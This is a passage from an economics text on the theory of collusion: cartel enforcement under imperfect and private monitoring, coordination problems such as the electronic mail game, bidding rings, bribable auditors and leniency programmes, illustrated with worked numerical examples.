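A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much imperfect observation can matter. A cartel earns a total profit of 100 in each round and divides it equally, so each of n members receives v = 100/n. A member who undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one round, a gain of g = 100 − v. The discount factor δ is 0.9. After each round, the members see a signal that is good or bad. It is bad with probability p = 0.1 if nobody cheated (a false alarm) and with probability q = 0.8 if somebody did. After a bad signal,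 the members permanently return to competing and earn nothing.

Let V be the value of membership to someone who keeps to the agreement. He earns v now, and with probability 1 − p the cartel survives into the next round. So V = v + δ(1 − p)V, which gives

V = v/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

A cheat earns v + g now, but the cartel then survives only with probability 1 − q. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ δ(q − p)V.

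The right-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. It depends on q − p because a false alarm might have ended the cartel anyway, so the only deterrent is the extra risk that cheating adds.

| Members | Share per round | Gain from cheating | Expected loss from cheating | Shortest price war that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 166 | 2 rounds |
| 3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 111 | 6 rounds |
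| 4 | 25 | 75 | 83 | 18 rounds |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 66 | none |

At most four members can sustain collusion. With perfect observation (p = 0 and q = 1), the same discount factor would be just enough for ten. The last column shows what happens if a bad signal triggers a temporary price war, as in the Green–Porter model, instead of permanent competition. A two-member cartel needs a war of only two rounds to deter cheating, which makes membership worth 427 to each member, compared with 263 if the first bad signal ends the cartel for good.

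False alarms do more damage here than missed cheating. Eight members could collude if the signal never gave a false alarm and missed one cheat in five, whereas only five could if it caught every cheat and gave a false alarm one time in ten. Missed cheating weakens the threat of punishment, while false alarms also reduce the value of colluding, which members stand to lose. Even if members were so patient that their discount factor was very close to 1, no more than seven could collude under this plan. With perfect observation, there would be no upper limit.

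The limit of seven applies to members who judge each round separately. They could do better by collecting evidence over many rounds before deciding whether to punish, as Roy Radner showed in 1985. But the example assumes the same error rates for every group size, while in Stigler's calculations cheating is easier to hide when there are more sellers.

The earlier point that a hundred sellers could collude if they can respond every month also needs correcting. In his lecture slides *Topics in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a general result he proved with Takuo Sugaya. Cooperation is impossible if monitoring is too imprecise relative to 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, and possible if monitoring is precise enough. Shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1, but each round then provides less evidence. If the seller in the dice example checks his sales every day instead of every week,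 he has only one or two customers a day to go by. When patience and noise increase together, players can typically sustain some cooperation but not full cooperation.

### When members see different things

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they always agree on whether a price war has started. Stigler's sellers each see only their own sales, which theorists call private monitoring. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of this case to the players having no information in common. If one seller has a terrible month and starts a price war, another who noticed nothing wrong will see it as an unprovoked attack.

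Wolitzky illustrates the problem with a two-round game. In the first round, a prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if they both cooperate and 0 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. The second round represents the rest of their relationship. If both choose "good" they earn 3 each, if both choose "bad" they earn 1 each, and if their choices differ they earn nothing.

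If both players see exactly what happened, they can cooperate in the first round and choose "good" in the second, threatening to choose "bad" if either defects. Defecting gains a player 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. Now suppose each player instead gets a private signal of what the other did, and any signal may be wrong. If one player sees a bad signal, she concludes that it is wrong, because in equilibrium the other player cooperated. If errors in the two signals are independent, she also learns nothing about what he saw. He will most probably choose "good", so she should too. But if bad signals never lead to punishment, defecting in the first round is safe, so both players will defect.

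This happens however small the chance of error, as long as it isn't zero. Hitoshi Matsushima proved a more general version for repeated games in 1991. The results assume that errors are independent, players don't randomise, and players ignore information that reveals nothing about the others. Cooperation becomes possible again if one of these assumptions fails.

The assumption that sellers' signals are independent is the easiest to doubt. If a market-wide shock causes the bad signals, a seller who sees one can expect that the others have too, and the situation is close to Green and Porter's model. Theorists have also built equilibria in which each player is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the other has seen. With these and related methods, they have proved folk theorems for very general kinds of private monitoring. Wolitzky questions how realistic such equilibria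 are, because an indifferent player might act on any passing preference instead of carrying out the required punishment.

Large groups can sometimes cooperate with even less information. Suppose players meet in random pairs and each sees only what the current partner does, without knowing who that partner is. Kandori showed in 1992 that sufficiently patient players can cooperate if anyone who meets a defector defects from then on. A single defection then spreads through the group and eventually harms the player who started it. But the threat is not entirely credible, because a patient player who meets a defector early may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread. And if the group grows while patience stays the same, the punishment eventually comes too late to deter defection.

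### What communication repairs

Members can tell one another what they have seen so that they all have the same information, but they may lie. If members who exceed their sales quotas must compensate the others, a member that has secretly undercut its rivals has a reason to underreport its sales.

If everyone knows the size of the market, a false sales report is easy to detect. Suppose the six sellers in the dice example report their sales each week. If a seller who had 14 customers reports only 10, the reports add up to 56, when everyone knows there are 60 buyers. The others can't tell who lied, but they know somebody did, and the threat of a general price war is enough to keep patient sellers honest.

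The problem is harder when the size of the market fluctuates and members can't observe it, because a low total of reported sales may then be genuine. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, prove that members can still report truthfully and keep to the collusive price if total demand is not too volatile. They designed their model to match how actual cartels operated, such as those for lysine and citric acid in the 1990s. The model assumes that total demand doesn't depend on the price, which is more plausible for an ingredient with few substitutes than for most goods.

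Compensation also has an advantage over price wars because the money stays within the cartel. *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1991) changes the Green–Porter model so that each firm sells a distinct product at its own price. The pattern of prices then shows which firm probably defected, so the cartel can use side payments from that firm instead of punishing the whole group. Spector (2015) finds that exchanging sales figures can help a cartel even when all the figures later become public. Members who learn early of an unexpected swing in market shares can correct it by reallocating sales, which reduces the need for price wars.

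But more information does not always help a cartel. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* examines why some cartels have kept their members' figures secret from one another. When members have divided up a market, a firm that knows how business is going in another member's territory also knows when it would profit most from breaking the agreement and selling there.

Communication also creates evidence. Stigler thought that fixing market shares and checking output was the best way to prevent secret price cuts, and noted that legal cartels often did so. This is risky for illegal cartels because side payments and output records leave traces that investigators can find. Carlton and Peltzman point out that frequent meetings and messages also raise the chance of getting caught, so Stigler's sellers have to rely mainly on their own sales records.

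## Theory: agreeing on terms when members know different things

The threats described so far sustain an arrangement once the members have settled on one. Under the folk theorem, they have a huge range of prices and market shares to choose from. Sellers who can meet can bargain over which to adopt, but those who can't have to guess what the others will do.

### Choosing one arrangement among many

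Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often solve this kind of problem by picking the option that stands out. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Economists call such an option a focal point. It may be no better than the alternatives, but each person expects the other to notice it too.

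Sellers could use a round number, last year's price or an equal split as a focal point. An equal split would not work for the two sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.3, because the impatient one needs at least 70 per cent of the market. Sellers who know different things about the market may also disagree about which option is obvious.

Aiming for the best equilibrium may be risky even when everyone can see which one it is. The altered soft-drink game, where undercutting pays only 8 million, is an example of what game theorists call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The high price pays a seller 10 million if his rival also charges it and 7 million if his rival charges the low price. The low price pays him 8 million and 9 million in the same two cases. If he thinks his rival is equally likely to choose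 either price, he expects 8.5 million whichever he chooses.

Now suppose that a seller left alone at the high price earns only 5 million. Against a rival equally likely to charge either price, the high price earns 7.5 million on average and the low price still earns 8.5 million. The low price is now risk-dominant, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's term for the equilibrium a player would choose given those odds. Both sellers charging the high price is still an equilibrium, and the better one for both, but a seller will try it only if he is more than two-thirds sure that his rival will too.

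This confidence is harder to achieve in a large group. Suppose a scheme works only if all 20 members join, and each joins with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all join is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each member would have to join with probability 0.995. If any 17 members were enough, the scheme would succeed 87 per cent of the time with each member's probability still at 0.9.

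Price-fixing is fragile when each seller could supply the whole market, because a single outsider can take all the customers. If outsiders have little capacity, a cartel can work without them. The 12 per cent figure also assumes that members decide independently. If they all react to the same news in the same way, the chance that all 20 join could be as high as 90 per cent.

### Why confirmations never suffice

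A cautious seller might promise to raise its price only if the others do the same. It then needs to know that the others received the promise, and they need to know that it knows. The computer scientist Jim Gray described this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses it in detail.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. If both attack at the same time, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger who may be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

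General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He can't tell whether it arrived, so he won't attack without a confirmation. General B receives the message and sends a confirmation, but he knows that A won't attack without it, so B won't attack until he knows that it arrived. A must therefore confirm the confirmation, and the same problem arises with that message.

No plan for exchanging messages that might be lost can guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose one could, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the receiver must attack even if it doesn't arrive, since otherwise the sender might attack alone. The plan therefore works with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The only plan left is to attack without any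 communication, which the generals have no basis for doing.

Each delivered message adds one layer of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan, and after the second, A knows that B knows it. A and B can be certain of attacking simultaneously only if they have common knowledge of the plan, which includes every such layer.

Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when delivery is guaranteed. Suppose a message always arrives, either at once or after one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that it has arrived, and each further layer of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so the sender and recipient never reach common knowledge. They would reach it if the delay were fixed and known. A shared clock would also work, because a message stamped with the time of sending becomes common knowledge once the longest possible delay has passed.

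Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither practical computer systems nor groups of people can acquire common knowledge of a new fact. Yet people and computers coordinate all the time, because they rarely need certainty or perfect simultaneity. Two petrol stations that raise their prices an hour apart lose little. If messages always arrive within a known interval, everyone can rely on the others to act within that interval. If messages may get lost, no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too, but it is easy to design one that works with high probability.

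### The electronic mail game

High probability may still not be enough when the players act in their own interest. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players who face one of two coordination games, but only one of them learns which game it is. Their computers then automatically confirm each message until one gets lost. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the problem using the two generals.

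Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability 0.2, and only the first general knows whether it is. If it is unprepared, he sends a message and the automatic confirmations begin. Each message gets lost with probability 0.01. A joint attack on an unprepared enemy is worth 1 to each general, any other attack costs the attacker 3, and staying put is worth 0. A general will therefore attack only if he is at least 75 per cent sure of success. The reasoning then goes as follows:

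1. If the second general receives no message, the enemy is prepared with a probability of 96 per cent. He stays put.
2. If the first general knows that the enemy is unprepared but gets no confirmation, either his message or the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. In that case the second general stays put, so the chance of success is below 50 per cent. The first general stays put too.
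3. If the second general receives one message but no reply to his confirmation, he faces the same odds. More likely than not, the first general is in the position described in step 2 and will stay put. So the second general does as well.

The same argument applies however many messages get through, so the generals never attack. If they reliably obeyed an order to attack after the first message, they would attack together in 99 per cent of the cases where the enemy was unprepared. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination is much easier among agents who follow rules than among agents who pursue their own interests.

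The result depends on staying put being risk-dominant. If the loss from a failed attack were only 0.9, a general would attack even if the chance of the other attacking were slightly below half, and attacking after the first message would be an equilibrium. The result also depends on the confirmations. If only one message were possible, the first general would be 99 per cent sure that it had arrived and would attack, and so would the second on receiving it. When both generals expect confirmations, a missing one gives a general reason to doubt that the other will attack.

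The outcome also depends on how the information is passed on. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. But Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the difficulty of coordinating persists with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all at once. This difficulty arises only if each player can follow a very long chain of reasoning, and experiments give reason to doubt that people can.

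### Almost common knowledge

Game theorists use common p-belief to measure how close players are to common knowledge, an idea that Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, credits to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. If players could coordinate under common knowledge of the game, they can almost always coordinate under common p-belief, as long as p is close enough to 1.

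Suppose a public announcement says that the enemy is unprepared, and each general hears it with probability 0.95. Anyone who hears it is 95 per cent sure that the other did too, so when both hear it, the news is common 0.95-belief. They need only 75 per cent, so they can attack. A hundred private confirmations do not achieve this, because the general whose last message went unanswered always thinks it probably never arrived. Morris shows that one player can be almost sure that the other is almost sure of an event, and so on without end, even though the event is not common p-belief for any p above one-half. Common p-belief is more demanding because, at every layer, each player must be confident about both players' beliefs at once.

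This suggests that one meeting of all the members, or a public announcement of the kind Harrington places in the grey area, can help colluding sellers agree on terms more than a long private correspondence can.

Sellers also have many prices to choose from, whereas the generals only have to decide whether to attack. Morris and Shin consider players who each want to match the others' actions as closely as possible, when the best common action depends on circumstances. Even if the players have common p-belief about those circumstances, with p very close to 1, the only equilibria are those in which everyone takes the same fixed action whatever the circumstances. Sellers who try to match one another's prices have a similar problem, although the model is not of a cartel. They may find it easier to keep to a fixed price than to one that follows the market.

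### Bidding rings

Members of a cartel often have a reason to lie about their costs, which the theory so far has left out. The cartel earns most if its lowest-cost member does the work, but each member knows only its own costs. *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) studies this problem among bidders who collude in an auction.

Suppose a town council invites bids for a road contract and will pay at most 100,000 euros. Four firms are interested, and each firm's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 60,000 and 100,000. If they compete, the firm with the lowest cost wins and earns 8,000 on average. If they colluded and that firm were paid the full 100,000, it would earn 32,000 on average, which the four could share. But if they simply ask each other for their costs, they will learn nothing, since every firm will claim the lowest possible cost to win.

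McAfee and McMillan find that a ring that can't make side payments, which they call a weak ring, can do no better than have its members submit identical bids and leave the choice of winner to chance. In the example, all four bid 100,000. On average, the winner's cost is then 80,000 and the ring earns 20,000. A firm could prove that its costs are low by bidding less, but the council would keep the difference, and the ring would lose more from the lower price than it gained from the lower cost. The result requires members' costs to be independent and to follow the same distribution, which must also meet a technical condition, as it does in the example. If identical bids would look suspicious, the members can take turns winning and earn the same average profit.

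A strong ring, which can make side payments and keep new firms out, in effect holds its own auction before the real one. Each firm offers a sum for the right to be the only serious bidder, and the firm with the highest offer divides that sum among the others. In the example, a firm does best to offer 60 per cent of what it would earn from the contract at the full price. A firm with a cost of 68,000 would earn 32,000, so it offers 19,200. If it wins, it pays 6,400 to each of the other three and keeps 12,800. Firms with higher costs offer less, because overpaying for the contract would leave them worse off. The firm with the lowest cost therefore wins, and the ring earns the full 32,000. The ring has to exclude newcomers because the payments would attract firms that wanted only to collect a share.

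In this example, a ring that avoids side payments, perhaps because they leave evidence, gives up 12,000 of a possible 32,000. In the model, members obey the ring by assumption. But a firm that has agreed to lose could still bid 99,000, so the ring also needs the threats described in the earlier sections.

### Large cartels and the right to refuse

Side payments may not be enough to secure an agreement if members can refuse to sign. In *Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs*, Cramton and Palfrey (1990) consider firms that know their own costs before they decide whether to accept an agreement. If any firm refuses, they all compete.

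A firm with very low costs expects to do well in competition, so it will accept a cartel agreement only if promised at least as much profit. But the more the cartel pays such firms, the more the others gain by claiming low costs too. Cramton and Palfrey find that this problem rules out the monopoly outcome in large cartels, whether the firms would otherwise compete on price or quantity.

Suppose ten price-setting firms face linear demand, and each firm's costs are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the highest price that any buyer would pay. A monopolist with no costs would earn 100. A firm with no costs, competing with nine others that do not know this, can expect to earn about 33. If the cartel wants the monopoly outcome and honest cost reports, and has no money beyond its own profits, it can promise that firm at most 25, so the firm will refuse to join. If costs differed less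 from firm to firm, this firm would have a smaller advantage in competition and would be easier to satisfy.

Cramton and Palfrey find two cases in which a large cartel can overcome the problem. The first is when the agreement does not need unanimous approval, because the other members can then outvote a firm that would prefer competition. This suits a legal cartel better than an illegal one, which can't go to court to make a dissatisfied member abide by the vote. The second is when the uncertainty is about a cost that all the firms share, such as the future price of a raw material. Perfect collusion is then possible even if every firm has to approve.

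### Rigid prices and traded market shares

Firms that interact repeatedly have other ways to deal with private costs. Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell studied these methods in 2001, and again in 2004 with Chris Sanchirico. In their models, firms can see one another's prices but not costs, which change at random from round to round.

Suppose two sellers face buyers who want a million units a round and will pay up to 10 euros a unit. Each round, each seller's cost per unit is either 4 or 6 euros, with equal probability. Together, the sellers would earn the most if both charged 10 euros and the seller with lower costs served the whole market whenever their costs differed. Their combined profit would then average 5.5 million euros a round. But under this arrangement, a seller with high costs would earn an average of 1 million euros by admitting it and 3 million by claiming low costs.

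One solution is to ignore costs. If both sellers always charge 10 euros and share the market equally, they earn 5 million, and neither has a reason to lie about its costs. They forgo half a million because the higher-cost seller sometimes makes units that its rival could have made more cheaply.

They could instead let a seller with low costs charge less, so that it wins the whole market when its rival's costs are high. The lower price would have to be no more than about 7.33 euros to stop a high-cost seller from imitating a low-cost one, and joint profit would drop to 3.5 million. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico proved that for many cost distributions a rigid price is the best scheme for patient firms, if any punishment has to hurt all of them equally.

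| Arrangement | Average joint profit per round, in millions |
|---|---|
| Competition | 1.0 |
| Lower price when costs are low | 3.5 |
| Same price, equal shares | 5.0 |
| Cheaper seller serves the market | 5.5 |

Sellers must be somewhat more patient to sustain the rigid price than to collude in the basic model. A seller with low costs gains 3 million by undercutting the rigid price but loses 2 million in each later round if the sellers compete from then on. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.6, compared with 0.5 for two sellers with identical, known costs. Less patient firms may have to lower the price that members charge when their costs are low, so that those members gain less by undercutting.

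Patient firms can do even better by trading market shares, as Athey and Bagwell showed in 2001. A seller with high costs gives up its current sales in return for some of the other seller's sales in later rounds when both have the same costs and their joint profit doesn't depend on who produces. In the example, those later sales must be worth at least 2 million, or a seller with high costs would still claim to have low ones, and no more than 3 million, or a seller with low costs would claim to have high ones. If costs can take only a few values and the firms are patient enough, this scheme can earn them the full 5.5 million.

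It works less well if costs change slowly, since a seller with high costs today will probably still have high costs when repayment is due. In later work, Athey and Bagwell found that if each firm's costs never change, patient firms generally do best with a rigid price again. So a price that stays the same while firms' costs differ may be a sign that a cartel has solved its information problem by giving up some profit.

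All these firms can at least see one another's prices. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel may still enforce an agreement when it observes none of its members' prices, sales or costs.

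## Theory: auditors who could collude

A principal chooses its auditors' pay, their punishments and how many to send, so the theory of bribable auditors is mostly about how to set these to make bribery unprofitable, and how much that costs.

### The price of one honest auditor

The tax inspector's bonus of 10,000 euros was too small to keep her honest, because the company's owner stood to save 100,000. Economists call the 100,000 the owner's rent, meaning what he gains from knowing something the tax authority doesn't. A bonus of 100,000 would be enough, but then the authority would hand over everything she recovers and still have to pay her wages.

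In Tirole's 1986 model, the supervisor holds hard evidence, which she can hide but not invent. The principal loses nothing by offering only contracts that make bribery unprofitable, because it can pay the supervisor openly whatever the agent would have paid her in secret. But the payment can be large, and the principal has only one supervisor.

Heavier fines for the owner do not solve the problem. If he also faces a penalty of 50,000, he will pay up to 150,000 for the auditor's silence. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that punishing a manager more severely raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. They also compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but can be bribed, with external auditors, who are honest but expensive. The best contract may call for external audits at random.

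### Two auditors at once

Sometimes no incorruptible auditor is available. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, showed that two bribable auditors can police each other, so adding a second doesn't have to mean finding someone else to watch her.

The authority sends both auditors to the same owner at the same time. Each learns the truth, obtains proof of it and reports separately. If the reports agree, the auditors receive only their wages. If they differ, the honest auditor can prove her case and collects a reward R, while the liar suffers a punishment P. The owner offers each of them a bribe B for a clean report.

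Suppose the rent is 100, in thousands of euros, so the owner can offer each auditor at most 50. Let the reward be 60 and the punishment 70. The table shows what each auditor gains or loses apart from her wage.

| | Auditor 2 reports the truth | Auditor 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 reports the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −20 |
| Auditor 1 lies | −20, 60 | 50, 50 |

If auditor 2 is honest, auditor 1 gets 0 by telling the truth and loses 20 by lying. If auditor 2 lies, auditor 1 gets 60 by telling the truth, which exposes her, and 50 by lying too. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy for both, although each would get 50 more if both lied. The principal has deliberately put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

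This requires P ≥ B, so that an auditor has no reason to lie when her colleague is honest, and R > B, so that she has a reason to tell the truth when her colleague lies. Unequal bribes do not help the owner, because he would need to pay each auditor at least 60 to stop her exposing the other, and the total of 120 is more than he stands to save.

The authority recovers the full 100 and never pays the reward. Its only extra cost is the second auditor's wage.

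If the reward were only 40, an auditor who expected her colleague to lie would lie as well, since 50 is more than 40. There would then be two equilibria, one in which both auditors tell the truth and one in which both lie, and the auditors would prefer the second. A larger punishment would not change this, because the authority punishes an auditor only when the reports differ.

### A second auditor who may not come

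Kofman and Lawarrée suspected that schemes with a second auditor are rare because they double the cost of auditing. Sending the second auditor only occasionally would cost less, but this can fail no matter how much the punishment is increased to compensate.

Suppose the authority sends one auditor. If she reports the hidden income, the audit ends. If she files a clean report, the authority sends a second auditor with probability 0.2. It never tells an auditor whether she is first or second. An auditor who refuses a bribe earns a reward of 95 only if she is second and the first one lied.

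Suppose ten owners each hide 100, and every auditor expects the others to lie. The owners receive twelve visits on average, ten from first auditors and two from second auditors. If all twelve auditors refused bribes while still expecting the others to lie, two of them could hope for the reward, which comes to 190 in total, or 15.8 per auditor. Each auditor would therefore accept any bribe above 15.8. The owners save 1,000 in total, so they can afford to pay each of the twelve auditors up to 83.3. The punishment does not affect this calculation, because no report contradicts another while everyone lies, and so nobody is punished.

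Raising the reward to 100 would increase the smallest acceptable bribe to only 16.7. If the punishment is large enough, there is also an honest equilibrium, because an auditor who expects the next one to be honest will not risk taking a bribe. The auditors' beliefs about one another determine which equilibrium occurs. Kofman and Lawarrée expected the collusive one because the owner and both auditors do better in it.

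The authority could instead always tell the second auditor that she is second. She then knows that her colleague lied, and she wants at least 95 to keep quiet. The owner will pay it, because silence still saves him 100. The first auditor foresees this, so she feels safe and accepts a token bribe. Across the ten owners, bribing the two second auditors costs 190, far less than the 1,000 the owners save.

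Deterrence returns if the authority tells the second auditor her position only some of the time, and the owner cannot find out whether she knows. Suppose it tells her half the time, so that one of the two second auditors who visit the ten owners knows that her colleague lied. She would want 95 to stay silent, but the owner offers her the ordinary bribe because he cannot distinguish her from the others. She refuses it and exposes the first auditor.

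The sums now look like this:

1. One of the ten owners loses his rent, so the owners save 900 between them. They pay eleven bribes, ten to first auditors and one to the uninformed second auditor.
2. By accepting, the uninformed second auditor gives up a reward of 95, and one of the ten first auditors suffers the punishment P. The eleven bribes must therefore total at least 95 + P.
3. Collusion is impossible if 95 + P is more than 900, which means a punishment above 805.

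In general, let π be the rent, γ the probability of a second visit and ξ the probability that the authority tells the second auditor her position. The punishment must satisfy

P > [π − γ(1 − ξ)R]/(γξ) − π.

The reward must also exceed π/(1 + γ − γξ), which is 90.9 in the example. With a smaller reward, the owner could afford to offer second auditors enough to silence even those who know they are second.

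Sending the second auditor half the time instead of one time in five would reduce the required punishment from 805 to 205. Letting her learn her position more often also reduces it, to about 574 if she learns it 70 per cent of the time, but the reward must then be at least 94.3. As ξ approaches 1, the minimum reward approaches the whole rent. The authority in the main example skips four out of five second audits, but this requires a punishment more than eight times the rent. Few auditors could pay that in money. Kofman and Lawarrée had non-monetary punishments in mind, from loss of face to imprisonment.

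### What the design takes for granted

These auditors never make mistakes, and they cannot frame an innocent owner. Each has evidence that would prove an honest report. If auditors sometimes misread the books, two honest ones would occasionally disagree, and the authority might punish one of them for an error. A punishment of 805 would then be hard to defend and would make it difficult to recruit auditors.

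The reward also cannot exceed the rent. If it did, an owner and an auditor could both gain by agreeing that she would expose him and they would split the reward. Kofman and Lawarrée called their negative result knife-edge because it depends on this limit. If the reward were even slightly above 100, telling the second auditor her position every time would deter collusion. They presented the result to show how much difference a little uncertainty makes, and did not claim that it is robust.

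The auditors must not talk to each other, and they must not meet repeatedly. The formula for the critical discount factor shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose the same two auditors always worked together on similar cases, with the bribe of 50 and reward of 60 from the first table. An auditor who exposed her colleague would gain 10 once and then earn only her wage in later rounds, because neither would trust the other again. The critical discount factor would be (60 − 50)/(60 − 0), or about 0.17, so all but the most impatient pairs could keep colluding. Even if the reward were at its ceiling of 100, the factor would be only 0.5. A government or a large company can avoid repeated pairings by drawing auditors from a large pool, and Kofman and Lawarrée thought it reasonable to assume that such employers have one.

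### Colluders with secrets from each other

So far we have assumed that the owner knows exactly how large a bribe an auditor would need to keep quiet, but in practice he may not. Suppose he faces one auditor, whose bonus for an honest report is 20. Half of all auditors will keep quiet for a bribe of 20. The other half are more afraid of exposure and want 70.

An owner who could tell the two kinds of auditor apart would bribe both, since either price is below 100. If he can't, he has to make everyone the same offer. Offering 70 always works and leaves him 30. Offering 20 works half the time and leaves him 80 when it does, or 40 on average. So he offers 20, and half the auditors report him, even though a deal would have made both sides better off. If he could tell the auditors apart, the authority would need a bonus above 50 to get honest reports from the more fearful ones.

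Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, made this friction part of the general theory of contracts. Economists had usually assumed either that the members of a group could not enforce a secret agreement, or that the principal could prevent one at no cost. In Martimort and Laffont's model, the members can communicate and collude, but each has private information. A mediator designs their secret agreement, or side contract, and wants the group to do as well as possible but doesn't know the members' secrets. The mediator has to give each member a reason to be truthful, which limits what the group can achieve.

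The analysis changes when people's private information is correlated. For example, two farmers who would share an irrigation canal may each know privately what it is worth to him. If dry weather makes it valuable to one, it is probably valuable to the other. A planner who wants them to pay according to the canal's value can check each farmer's claim against the other's by making his payment depend partly on what his neighbour reports. As long as the farmers act separately and the stakes can be large enough, even a slight correlation lets the planner learn the truth without paying the farmers to reveal it. The planner then achieves what economists call the first best, the most efficient outcome that would be possible if nobody had secrets.

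If the farmers collude, they can make their reports match. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) derives the best contract the planner can offer in this kind of problem. It shows that the planner loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave the group no profitable side contract, which is the counterpart of Tirole's result for a single supervisor. The best such contract falls short of the first best. A slight correlation helps the planner only slightly, whereas without collusion it would remove the problem entirely. When the correlation is almost perfect, the outcome is close to the first best.

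Comparing reports is therefore most fragile when the information behind them is only loosely related. The paired tax auditors are at the other extreme, because both see the same books.

### Contracts that withstand collusion

A principal can also try to make collusion harmless. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) proved that in a large class of cases, the principal can obtain any payoff when the agents collude that it could obtain if they did not. The contract works for many ways the agents might organise their collusion. The result holds whether or not the agents' information is correlated, but it requires them to be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff and not about how much it varies.

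The simplest example is selling the whole task to the agents. Suppose half the companies in a town each owe 100,000 euros in hidden tax and the other half owe nothing. The tax authority could sell the right to collect the money for 50,000 euros per company. It keeps that payment whatever the buyer and the owners later agree between themselves. Governments that practised tax farming did much the same.

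An auditor who buys the right to audit must pay in advance and bear the risk of finding nothing, which few salaried inspectors could do. Kofman and Lawarrée assumed that auditors cannot buy this right. Selling the right protects the authority's revenue but does not show which companies cheated, so it would be little use to a principal who needs the report itself, such as a regulator checking whether aircraft are safe.

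Che and Kim extended their result to groups in which only some agents collude, provided the contract can protect the others. The class of favourable cases is large, but it does not include Laffont and Martimort's problem.

Many auditors know the people they assess before the principal offers any contract. Mookherjee and colleagues (2020) give the examples of credit rating agencies and borrowers, and of regulators and private utilities. In their model, the expert and the agent can also collude over whether to accept the principal's contract.

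### Leniency for cartels

Competition authorities use a similar idea against cartels. They cannot send paired auditors into a cartel's secret meetings, but every member is a witness, and a leniency programme gives each one an incentive to report the others.

In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (2003), Motta and Polo showed that leniency can also encourage cartels to form. In their model, an authority opens a review of an industry with some probability in each round. If a firm confesses, the authority convicts the whole cartel at once. If all the firms stay silent, the authority needs another round to investigate and may fail to convict them. Convicted firms pay a fine, compete for one round and then start colluding again. Any firm that cooperates pays a smaller fine, even if the others cooperate too.

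A cartel therefore has to agree on what its members will do in a review as well as what they will charge. They can agree to stay silent, or they can agree that everyone will confess as soon as a review begins, pay the reduced fine and resume the cartel afterwards. Under the second plan, confessing does not betray the other members, and the reduced fine is a regular cost of running the cartel.

Suppose the two soft-drink makers, with their profits of 12, 10 and 9 million dollars, have a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that the fine is 5 million dollars each, the authority wins 60 per cent of the cases in which nobody confesses, and leniency cancels the whole fine. Motta and Polo's formulas then give the following outcomes.

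| Chance of a review in each round | Without leniency | With leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 41% | They collude and stay silent | They collude and confess when reviewed |
| 41% to 70% | They do not collude | They collude and confess when reviewed |
| Above 70% | They do not collude | They do not collude |

In the middle row, leniency allows a cartel to form that the full fine would have deterred. In the top row, the cartel forms with or without leniency, but leniency raises the chance of conviction from 60 to 100 per cent and frees the authority's staff to open other cases.

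Motta and Polo concluded that an authority with limited resources should use leniency, because it is usually in the position shown in the top row. An authority with enough money to deter cartels outright would do better without leniency. An authority that can hardly ever prove its case gets no confessions. In the example, the firms stay silent if the chance of conviction is below 35 per cent, even when a firm that confesses pays no fine.

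Small reductions in the fine can be useless too. If leniency only halved the fine, these firms would never confess, even if conviction were certain, because confessing would bring forward both the fine and the loss of profits. Motta and Polo found that an authority that uses leniency at all should cancel the fine entirely. It must also accept confessions after a review has begun, because in their model a firm that could earn leniency only beforehand would have no reason to come forward. In 1993, fifteen years after introducing its leniency programme, the United States opened it to firms already under review.

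### Paying the informer

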